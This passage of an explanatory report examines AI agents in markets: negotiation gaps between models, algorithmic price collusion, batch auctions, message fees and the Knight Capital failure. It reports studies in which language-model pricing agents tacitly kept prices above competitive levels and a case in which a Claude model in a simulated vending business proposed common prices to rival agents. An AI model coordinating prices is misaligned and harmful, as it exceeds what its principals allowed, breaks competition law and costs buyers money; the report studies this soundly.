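| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |

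The two worst models are the only ones that don't reason through a problem before answering. This may be the main reason they did worse, but they are also the oldest models in the study. Leading models weren't perfect either. In 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies, three deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

Unequal splits haven't gone away in the same way. Even among the leading models, using a different company's model as the seller shifted 7–18 percentage points of the surplus. A user can therefore be fairly confident that a recent model won't sell a $300 bicycle for $200 if told not to, but much less confident that it will get $360 instead of $340.

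### Would the gap last?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise because some people have better agents than others, or have an agent when others don't. They suggest it could differ from earlier digital divides because people with good agents can hand over many complex tasks at once, and because those agents compete directly with other people's.

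Agents that avoid most bad deals may soon be cheap enough for everyone. In the supply negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, about as much as the much newer leading models. But a cheap agent can reach a sensible contract and still get a small share of its value against a stronger opponent. That disadvantage could remain if the best agents improve as quickly as the cheap ones.

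Whether a stronger agent is worth its price also depends on how much someone trades. Suppose it costs $20 more a month and improves each deal by $2.50, roughly the difference in Project Deal. It pays for itself only if someone makes at least 96 deals a year, so most households would do better with the cheaper agent. A shop that makes 10,000 deals a year would gain $25,000 before the extra fee. Someone buying a $500,000 home also has good reason to pay for a better agent, because even a 1% lower price would save $5,000.

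The largest gap may therefore be between businesses and their customers rather than between households. Consistent with this, *The Automated but Risky Game* found that a better model helped sellers more than buyers. Similarly, on exchanges, a few firms that traded constantly won most of the races for speed. Competition would limit this gap more for televisions than for a flat that only one landlord can offer.

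Some people were better at bargaining than others long before AI. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now provide mainly to the wealthy. A tenant who would otherwise have signed a lease without negotiating could gain from even a mediocre agent.

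The car experiment only partly supports this argument. With agents, people's results varied about as much as in human bargaining, or somewhat more. But everyone in the experiment had to negotiate, so it couldn't measure the benefit to someone who would otherwise have accepted the first price. Agents might help such people the most but still leave them with a smaller share than a skilled user would get.

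None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would switch to better agents. People would first have to notice that their own agent was weak. Anthropic needed 782 deals, many of them repeat sales of the same items, to measure a difference of less than $3 with reasonable confidence. A household that makes twenty deals a year, each for something different, couldn't detect that difference from its own results.

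## Would sellers' agents push prices up?

Buyers could lose money even if their agents bargain as well as the sellers' agents. Sellers' software might keep prices high across a market without the sellers agreeing to it. It might also charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay.

### How a program learns to punish price cuts

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles that cost them $10 each. Each shop's daily sales are 80 − 4 × its own price + 2 × the other shop's price. The table shows what a shop earns per day at two prices.

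| | Other shop charges $25 | Other shop charges $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $25 | $450 | $300 |
| Shop charges $20 | $500 | $400 |

Whatever the other shop does, charging $20 earns more that day, so competition should bring both shops down to $20. They can stay at $25 only if each expects that cutting its price would lose it money overall. A shop that cuts its price gains $50 a day until the other responds, then earns $50 a day less than when both charged $25, for as long as both charge $20. The cut earns an extra $350 if the other shop takes a week to notice, but only about $2 if the other shop's software reacts within an hour.

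Many experiments on this question use *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. The situation might be the prices that both shops charged the day before. The program tries prices at random, updates the table after each result, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest expected profit. Punishment can emerge by trial and error:

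1. One program tries $20 while the other charges $25, and earns $500.
2. The other program earns only $300. It learns to answer a cut by charging $20 as well, which earns it $400.
3. The first program finds that one day at $500 leads to several days at $400, so it lowers its estimate of what a cut is worth.
4. Both programs learn to return to $25, where they earn $450.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that pricing programs in simulated markets consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs, when demand was uncertain and when the number of sellers changed.

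### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which could buy AI pricing software from about 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing habits changed abruptly, for example by adjusting prices more often and responding to rivals faster. They counted a station as a user if at least two of three such habits changed within four weeks.

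Stations that bought the software might have had higher margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it. A brand's decision to support the software shouldn't depend on the manager of one station.

In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 38% when both used the software but didn't change when only one did. Prices rose by about 4 cents a litre. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than only predicting demand better. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only when all three used the software.

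The timing also fits a learning process. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had switched, and the stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that there is no direct evidence of illegal behaviour by any firm. Most competition laws forbid agreements between sellers, and a station that buys software on its own hasn't made such an agreement.

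### Higher prices without punishment

Fast software can also raise prices when no seller punishes anyone. MacKay and Brown's letter to the UK competition authority describes a pricing rule that lowers a seller's price by one cent for every three cents that a rival's price falls. If both kettle shops use this rule, a shop that cuts its price by $3 wins 10 extra customers instead of 12, because the other shop's price falls by $1. Price cuts become less profitable, and the price at which neither shop gains by changing rises from $20 to $21.25. As the rule comes closer to copying every change in full, the price approaches the $25 that a single owner of both shops would charge.

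Differences in speed have a similar effect. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked what five large online retailers charged for allergy medicines. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

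A retailer that can change its price only on Sundays expects a faster rival to undercut it within the hour. A low price would win it few customers, so it charges more to those who stay. The faster retailer can then raise its own price and still be cheaper. The fastest of the five retailers offers shoppers the best deal, but its speed may be one reason all five charge so much. In Brown and MacKay's simulation of this market, pricing software raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%.

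*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that, in theory, one seller that changes prices faster than its rivals is enough to push prices up. If it commits to undercutting any rival whose price is too low, even a rival that cares only about today's profit does best to charge more. Prices can end up worse for customers than if the two had colluded. This effect doesn't appear in the German results, where margins stayed the same when only one of two stations had the software.

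### Traders that hold back

Trading programs can learn to compete less too. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $20 is worth $21, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by 10 cents. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's purchases, each buys about 3,300 shares and makes about $1,110. If each bought only 2,500, each would make $1,250. The price would then stop at $20.50 instead of $20.67, so other investors would learn less from it about the share's value.

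In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market of this kind and found that Q-learning programs often learned to avoid trading aggressively. Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways this happened. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned that buying too much would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot of noise, a few bad results made the programs permanently abandon aggressive trading, even though it would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither happened.

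Both mechanisms made the market less liquid. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss the second, which involves no punishment. In a follow-up study, programs that could plan ahead pushed a share's price above its true value and profited from traders who follow trends.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that traders can't collude without an agreement or intent. That matters for the law, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. A larger problem is that nobody outside the trading firms knows which of them use such programs, so economists can't check the result against real trades. Goldstein argues that the simulations should still be a good guide, because a program doesn't behave differently just because it is in an experiment. But its behavior does depend on the market around it, and real markets are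 more varied than simulated ones.

### Language models as sellers

Critics of the earlier experiments point out that Q-learning is slow. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that markets of conventional programs that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle at competitive prices. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. Competitors could exploit such a program while it was still learning.

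Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation with the other seller. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, yet they quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level.

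Small changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version told agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, and another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were too high under both, but under the first version the two sellers together earned close to what a monopolist would.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided price cuts. When they replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars partway through a simulation, the agent charged substantially more. The main findings held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

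Agents that can message each other may propose common prices directly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, had suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Competition law already forbids people to make such agreements. Sellers might also coordinate through a shared supplier. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 lawsuits over RealPage, whose pricing software allegedly helped landlords coordinate on higher rents.

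### When high prices don't last

Whether agents keep prices high depends on how sellers set them up. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, two sellers offered identical goods and every customer bought from the cheaper one. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When they saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their plans every 25 rounds, prices moved towards cost. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what kept prices high.

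Having more sellers also helps keep prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran the same market with different numbers of agents, ten times for each number. The agents used a fairly small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Number of sellers | Average rounds until prices stayed high |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 rounds |

A stronger model might keep prices high with five sellers, but punishing a seller who cuts prices gets harder as the number of sellers grows. If one of a hundred plumbers cuts prices, the other 99 each lose little, and a price war would cost them far more than ignoring the cut.

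Punishment also requires sellers to meet the same rivals repeatedly and see those rivals' prices. Someone selling one bicycle has no future sales to protect. A supplier that negotiates in private can give a customer a discount that its rivals never hear about. The risk is therefore greatest where a few firms sell similar things at public prices, as petrol stations do.

### A different price for each customer

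Private negotiation makes it easier to charge each customer a different price. Dubé and Misra's field experiment, mentioned earlier, raised profit by 19% and cut customers' surplus by 23% at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), they first showed new business customers random monthly prices. They then trained a model to predict how customers with different characteristics would respond, and tested the prices it recommended on new customers.

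ZipRecruiter had been charging $99. The most profitable single price was $327, and switching to it would have raised profit by 55%. The 19% from personal prices came on top of that. Most customers were better off with personal prices than they would have been paying $327, but $327 was more than three times the old price, so many of them may still have paid more than $99.

The customers willing to pay the most lost the most. They tended to be larger firms, with around 20 employees compared with about 10 for more price-sensitive customers. Someone who cares more about small firms could therefore prefer personal prices even though customers as a whole lost out. The estimates treat ZipRecruiter as a monopolist, but a firm whose customers could easily switch to a rival would have less room to charge any of them more.

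Buyers may later punish a seller for charging unequal prices. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Seeing deeper discounts reduced these customers' later orders by 14.8% over 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. An agent that remembers every price could make such price comparisons routine.

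### Two fair agents and no deal

Personal prices can also prevent sales, as when two equally fair agents failed to agree on a bicycle because they had different estimates of what the buyer would pay. Xie's model gives the general condition. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on a share *σ*. Each applies its share to its own estimate of the value, so they trade only if

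(1 − *η*) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − *σ*) × buyer's estimate

If both shares are 20%, the seller's estimate is $500 and the buyer's is $450, the seller's agent asks for $400 and the buyer's agent won't pay more than $360. When the shares are equal, there is no deal if the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's.

The agents disagree about the value, so proof that the seller followed its rule would not close this gap, though evidence for the seller's higher estimate might. Proof that it followed the rule can still help by making the buyer less suspicious. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the seller can't prove that it holds back on price, so it lets its agent charge whatever brings in the most revenue, and the buyer demands at least 25% of the estimated value. With proof, the seller commits to a lower price, and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by about 29% before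 the cost of providing the proof. No experiment in Xie's paper tests whether real firms would behave this way.

### What buyers' agents could change

An agent that works only for its user could weaken sellers' power over prices in several ways, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Online comparison made life insurance cheaper in the 1990s, but comparison isn't always enough to keep prices down. German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, so drivers could already find the cheapest petrol nearby on their phones when margins rose. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, two sellers could keep prices high even though every customer chose the cheaper one. Comparison probably helps most when it brings in sellers the buyer would otherwise have missed, so that five compete instead of two.

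By pooling orders, buyers' agents could give sellers a stronger reason to undercut each other. Suppose the agents combine their users' orders into one for 600 kettles. If the two shops split it at $25 a kettle, each makes a profit of $4,500. A shop that wins the whole order by charging $20 makes $6,000. A price war that costs it $50 a day would have to last more than 30 days to outweigh the extra $1,500. This argument is theoretical. The experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues used fixed formulas to represent customers, so they can't show how sellers' agents would respond to pooled orders.

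**Hiding willingness to pay.** An agent can withhold its buyer's budget and browsing history, and some agents have paid more after revealing a budget. But hiding everything isn't always best. Dubé and Misra found in simulations that taking away some of the seller's data could reduce customers' total surplus further. For example, a small firm might lose a discount if the seller couldn't see its size. Its agent would do better to prove that the firm is small, although sellers might then assume that any firm that reveals nothing is large.

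In some simulated markets, a buyer able to wait could have paid less. When Bichler and colleagues paired differently designed sellers' agents, one kept its price high most of the time but sometimes lowered it briefly to win sales. A buyer's agent that checked prices constantly could buy during these dips. If most buyers did so, the seller would earn little between dips and might change its strategy. The simulated customers couldn't wait, so this is untested too. Waiting also doesn't help buyers who need a product immediately.

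Buyers' agents could also accidentally help sellers coordinate. Secret discounts appeal to sellers because rivals can't respond to prices they don't know about. But a buyer's agent will often try to get a better offer by telling one seller what another has quoted. If it forwards the quote as proof, it reveals to the second seller's software exactly who cut the price and by how much. The buyer may save money on this order, but sellers that expect their discounts to leak will have less reason to offer them.

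The German petrol market shows that margins can rise even when prices are public, and Clark and Ershov point out that the reporting rule lets software monitor rivals perfectly. This evidence can't show how much the rule contributed, because every station had to follow it throughout the study, and it doesn't show what happens when agents leak private quotes. An agent could reduce the risk by asking for sealed bids and keeping them confidential. It could also say that it has a better offer without naming the supplier, though in a market with only two suppliers, the other would know whose offer it was.

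## Would timed auctions, delays and message fees work outside exchanges?

A buyer who asks for sealed bids by Friday removes any reward for answering first. Budish and colleagues proposed doing the same on exchanges through batch auctions, which would execute all the orders from a short interval together at one price. Some exchanges have instead delayed messages or charged traders who send too many.

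### How a batch auction replaces speed with price

Take the earlier race, in which a market maker is offering 100 shares at $20.01 when news makes them worth $20.10, and the first rival to react gains nine cents a share. If the exchange collects orders for half a second instead, it might end up with this list:

| Order | When it arrived |
|---|---|
| Market maker: sell 100 at $20.01 | Before the news |
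| Firm A: buy 100 at $20.05 | First after the news |
| Firm B: buy 100 at $20.08 | A millionth of a second later |
| Firm C: buy 100 at $20.09 | A tenth of a second later |

Only 100 shares are for sale, so the price rises until just one firm still wants them. With prices in whole cents, that happens at $20.09. Firm C, the slowest, buys the shares and gains one cent on each. The market maker loses one cent a share instead of nine, and it would usually avoid even that loss by withdrawing its offer before the half-second ends.

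Speed still matters just before each auction. A rival that is a millisecond faster than the market maker can exploit news that arrives in the last millisecond, which is about 0.2% of all news. Longer intervals between auctions would reduce that share but leave prices out of date for longer, so Aldridge expects an intermediate interval to work best.

Another proposal, from *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022), is to let traders set an execution time for each order. When a fund buys the same shares on two exchanges, the first order to arrive reveals its plans, and fast traders can buy on the other exchange before the second order gets there. In the paper's example of an investor in Albany, New York, setting the execution time 150 milliseconds after sending makes more than 99% of such pairs execute together. This wouldn't protect a market maker from traders who react faster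 to public news. But an agent that needs 30 rooms in three hotels could use the same method to book all of them before any hotel's software detects that the others are filling up.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) was the only large exchange that still relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds, until 2020. It switched to continuous trading on March 23 to make the market more efficient and transparent, according to TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

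*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares shares in 100 of the exchange's largest companies with those of similar companies in South Korea. It leaves out the most turbulent months because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic. Market makers' losses to traders with newer information rose by 36%, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. The rest of what market makers charge, which covers their other costs and profits, fell by 11%. On balance, investors paid 5.1% more to trade, or about 57 cents extra on a $10,000 order. For the least traded third of these companies, the two effects cancelled out.

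Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. The company is a market maker, so it has an interest in the question. The paper reports that in Taiwan the number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled and price swings became smaller, while swings grew in Hong Kong, the comparison market. It estimates that investors save up to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, or about 20 cents on a $10,000 order.

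An auction market has no published spread, so Citadel Securities estimated costs from short-term price swings, while Indriawan and colleagues calculated a spread from the best orders left over after each auction. Indriawan and colleagues also matched individual companies, so their study is probably the better test of what investors paid. They found weak evidence that slightly fewer shares were on offer at the best price after the switch.

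Smaller companies may have benefited more. According to Aldridge, a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang found that continuous trading made shares in small and medium-sized companies more liquid and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The exchange also introduced new types of order on the same day, which may have caused some of these changes instead of the end of batching.

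### Why few exchanges use batches

Exchanges earn fees on trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose 5.8% after Taiwan's switch. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), a later summary of their work, adds that ordinary investors traded less, but extra trading by arbitrageurs more than made up for it. An exchange can therefore earn more from a design that raises its investors' costs. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers, and both would be worth less if speed mattered less.

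Exchanges that hold batch auctions tend to run them alongside continuous trading. Turquoise, a London platform, holds auctions at random moments every few seconds, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). The random timing makes it harder to send an order at the last instant. Batch auctions are growing in Europe, as Aldridge reports in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), but most don't set their own prices. When Europe's markets regulator reviewed them in 2019, 99.9% of orders took their price from another market.

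The European evidence on timed auctions is discouraging. When regulators restricted trading on venues that hide their offers, some of that trading moved to auctions lasting less than a second. Zhang and Ibikunle, in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, link the growth of these auctions to a decline in liquidity. The restrictions themselves may have caused part of the decline, because they closed off another way to trade.

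Waiting can also make traders worse off. In one of Aldridge's simulations, traders gained 52% more in total from continuous trading than from batches, because batches made even the most urgent traders wait and drove some others out of the market. The model leaves out what firms spend on speed, and its result depends on how much people mind a delay. A shopper who expects a delivery on Thursday loses almost nothing by waiting a minute.

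Matching orders in longer batches might make price crashes milder. Jagannathan (2022) took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches instead. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices, while one-minute batches made crashes much less severe. But traders might have sent different orders if they had known their orders would be batched.

### Which goods could trade in batches?

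A batch auction needs goods that are similar enough for bids to compete with each other, and a venue that can make everyone wait.

| Market | Are the goods alike? | Who could run the batches? |
|---|---|---|
| Concert tickets | Yes, within a price category | The organiser |
| Delivery slots | Yes, for the same area and hour | The shop |
| Ride-hailing | Nearly, apart from the distance to the driver | The ride company |
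| Computing capacity | Yes, for the same type of chip | A cloud company or marketplace |
| Used cars | No | Nobody, but an owner can set a deadline for offers |

Ticket sellers can end the race to buy first, without raising the price, by handling requests in batches. Suppose an organiser has 1,000 tickets at $80 and fans who would pay $200. It could collect requests for a day and then draw lots, and the winners would still pay $80. If it sold to the highest bidders instead, the price would rise towards $200 and most of the gain would go to the organiser. Being first wouldn't help in either case. But a draw needs a limit of one entry per person, or agents that used to race would enter thousands of times.

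Batches can also produce better matches. Suppose Ana orders a ride when one driver is three minutes away and another is four. Two seconds later Ben orders one, and the same drivers are two and eight minutes away from him. If the company immediately assigns Ana the nearest driver, she waits three minutes and Ben waits eight. If it considers both requests together, she waits four minutes and he waits two.

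If a cloud company with 500 chips and requests for 1,000 gave every customer half of what they asked for, the customers' agents would soon learn to ask for twice as many as they need. Citadel Securities makes a similar objection to batch auctions for shares. The cloud company would avoid the problem by charging whatever price brings requests down to 500, because customers would then have to pay for every chip they request.

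Some evidence comes from electricity, which, like computing capacity, is hard for suppliers to store. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a study that used data from the German electricity market and concluded that replacing continuous trading with frequent batches would reduce the volume of trade but make prices less erratic and trading cheaper.

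Batches with many buyers and sellers could also avoid most of the failed deals that private bargaining causes. In 1992, the economist Preston McAfee designed an auction for identical goods in which bidding honestly is everyone's best strategy. As Aldridge explains, it loses at most one worthwhile sale per batch, the one with the smallest gain. It sets prices from the bids of people who don't trade, so nobody who trades can get a better price by lying.

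Whoever runs the batches must not be able to exploit them. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, a specialised firm assembles a batch of transactions every 12 seconds and decides their order. Because each trade changes the price of the next, the firm can buy just before a customer's large purchase and sell just after it. A shopping platform that sold its own products could look at other sellers' sealed bids before making its own. Using one price for the whole batch removes the advantage of choosing the order, but the platform would also have to commit to its own bid before seeing the others.

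Used cars differ too much in mileage, condition and history for one price to cover a batch of them. An owner who sets a deadline ends the race for that car but doesn't produce a public price that other owners could use.

### Delaying messages

Some exchanges have added a *speed bump*, a brief delay that reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, at least 35 times the usual winning margin in the London races. But if every message waits equally long, the fastest one still arrives first. The delay helps only if something can bypass it, for example if the exchange can update old offers while new orders wait.

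Measured effects come mainly from the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas mention two studies of its speed bump with conflicting results. One found that trading conditions got worse, both on Alpha and on exchanges without a speed bump. The other found that liquidity improved mildly but Alpha lost a significant share of its business.

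Shops could use much longer delays than exchanges do, and for a different purpose, which is to catch mistakes. If orders became binding only after an hour, staff would have time to notice a pricing error such as the $90 laptop. Few laptop buyers need an answer sooner than that, but someone with a burst pipe can't wait an hour for a plumber to confirm.

Delays can also be unfair if only one side can cancel. Suppose an agent orders copper at $9,000 a tonne, the supplier has an hour to confirm, and the market price is equally likely to rise or fall by $50 in that time. The supplier cancels if the price rises and confirms if it falls, in which case the buyer pays $50 a tonne above the market price. On average, the buyer loses $25 a tonne. A fairer rule would let the supplier cancel only for obvious mistakes, such as a price less than half the usual one.

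### Fees for sending too many orders

An order-to-trade fee charges traders who send many orders for each trade they make. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) compares it to a charge for driving on busy roads, because every message takes up capacity that others need. Exchanges in several countries have tried these fees, with conflicting results.

Italy's stock exchange introduced a message fee in April 2012 for traders who sent more than 100 orders per trade in a day. The national regulator worried that rapidly cancelled orders gave a false picture of the market and could overload the exchange. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) found that depth collapsed in the most heavily traded shares and that each trade moved prices more, though spreads didn't change. Rival exchanges that traded the same shares didn't make up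 for the lost depth.

*Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2017) studied the same fee and found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. It covered 2011 to 2013 and used German companies and small Italian ones for comparison. Market makers may have adapted to the fee over that longer period. Neither study found that the fee made trading easier.

A fee like Italy's can penalize honest market makers. The market maker in the earlier example misled no one, but it sent 140 messages for every trade, which would have exceeded the Italian limit.

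In September 2012 the Oslo exchange began charging traders who sent more than 70 orders per trade in a month. To spare useful orders, it didn't count those that stayed open for over a second or improved on the best price. A few members had been sending more than 1,000 orders per trade in some shares. Jørgensen and colleagues found that the most active traders sent fewer orders after the fee began. Spreads, depth and volatility stayed about the same, so the fee didn't harm other traders or make trading cheaper for them.

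Canada's message fee had worse results. In 2012 Canada began basing its market surveillance charge on orders as well as trades, and traders couldn't tell in advance what their monthly bill would be. Fast market makers pulled back, and spreads widened by 9%, according to research that Jørgensen and colleagues cite.

India tried two message fees, both for contracts such as share futures. The National Stock Exchange introduced the first, which charged for all orders, because the number of messages was straining its computers. Aggarwal and colleagues found that traders sent fewer orders per trade and that liquidity improved, because market makers lost less to faster traders. The regulator later imposed a second fee in response to public concern about trading algorithms, but exempted market makers and any order within 1% of the latest price. Traders moved their orders closer to that price, and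 neither the overall number of orders per trade nor liquidity changed.

A message fee seems most useful when an exchange has a specific problem and traders can't easily avoid paying. The National Stock Exchange had overloaded computers, and it handled 98% of India's trading in these contracts. Some traders still moved their message-heavy strategies to the ordinary share market, which had no fee. Exemptions can protect useful offers, as in Oslo, but they can also make a fee pointless if traders qualify without changing their behavior much.

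### Charging for offers

In a negotiated market, the equivalent would be a small charge for each offer or enquiry. In the earlier example, contractors spent the whole value of a $50 job on 5,000 messages at a cent each. An extra charge of $1 per message would cut that to about 50 messages. The contractors would still spend $50, but more than $49 of it would go to whoever collects the charge instead of being wasted on sending messages.

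If the marketplace kept the message fees, it would earn more whenever agents flooded its users with messages. Paying the fees to the recipients would compensate them for the trouble of reading.

A message limit copied from an exchange would discourage ordinary search. An agent that asks 100 plumbers about one job sends more messages per deal than the Oslo exchange allowed, yet wide search is one of the main benefits of having an agent. Charging for the work a message causes would be better. A plumber's software can answer a question about hourly rates almost for free, but the plumber might charge $30 to come and measure a bathroom, and take it off the bill if the customer goes ahead.

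Even small charges can be a burden for poorer users. A tenant who writes to 40 landlords at $1 each pays $40, which may be a day's food for the family. A refundable $5 deposit avoids this cost, but 40 deposits tie up $200, so someone with $150 in the bank could contact only 30 landlords at a time. The rules would also have to specify when the recipient can keep a deposit, for example only if the sender backs out of an agreed deal.

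A free allowance of, say, 50 enquiries a week would spare most honest users the fee. It resembles the equal budgets of special currency that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. But the marketplace would have to check that each allowance belongs to a different person, or senders would open more accounts. Exchanges can avoid this problem because they know their members.

Marketplaces could also borrow Oslo's exemptions and not charge for offers that stay open for a day or beat the best price so far. The second Indian fee suggests that senders would look for the easiest way to qualify, perhaps by undercutting a rival by one cent. Requiring offers to beat the best price by at least 1% would discourage that. A marketplace that charged for messages might still lose users to competitors that didn't.

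### Market rules as a way to align agents

*Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that in markets it also depends on the market's rules. Agents that learn from experience may learn to do whatever those rules reward, including racing, stalling or withdrawing offers at a bad moment. Training them to behave well may not be enough if the rules reward bad behaviour.

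Inverso and colleagues propose describing market rules in precise mathematical terms, so that designers can prove some things about a market before it opens, such as that every trade respects the order of priority. Designers couldn't prove in this way that the market will be liquid, because that depends on what the agents do. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unclear how much it would improve agents' behaviour.

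The restaurant experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which agents favoured the first proposal to arrive, could be used to test a delay. A marketplace could hold all proposals for ten seconds and then deliver them at once, in random order. Restaurants would gain nothing by replying a second sooner, whichever model their customers used.

Aldridge notes that the new technical standards for AI agents cover tools, payment and identity, but not how to decide who gets scarce goods. Under one proposal, each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as price or delivery time, and the marketplace uses these reports to match users with goods. This takes much less effort than ranking every option. But the method guarantees good matches only under certain conditions, and agents can manipulate it. For example, an agent trying to get the last Saturday delivery slot could claim that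 its user cared only about delivery time.

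## Would spending limits, kill switches and trading halts work?

Timed auctions and message fees change what agents gain by acting quickly or often. They offer little protection against a malfunctioning agent, because it may keep buying however much it loses. In stock markets, brokers guard against this by limiting what each trader can do, and exchanges can halt trading for everyone.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

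Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its software began buying and selling billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault had been building up for years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one function of the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but left the code in place.
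2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told this function to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested the function again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers.
4. On August 1, 212 customer orders reached that server and switched on the old function. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders.

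The program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. The trades also affected other investors, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Knight had both warnings and limits, but neither stopped the program. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. If trading had stopped there and the loss had been proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

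Staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Limits checked before an order leaves

US regulators already required brokers to prevent this kind of accident. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send $720 million of orders.

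The resulting Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block apparent mistakes, such as wildly mispriced or duplicate orders. The broker must run these checks before an order reaches the exchange and, with few exceptions, must control them itself. Its chief executive must certify each year that the broker complies.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software failed. Knight had reviewed its safeguards, but mostly to confirm that the existing ones worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

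Other brokers have made mistakes with their limits too. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's regulator, lists failings such as leaving some types of order out of the checks and setting limits without considering how many shares are usually on offer.

### The shop that gave away its stock

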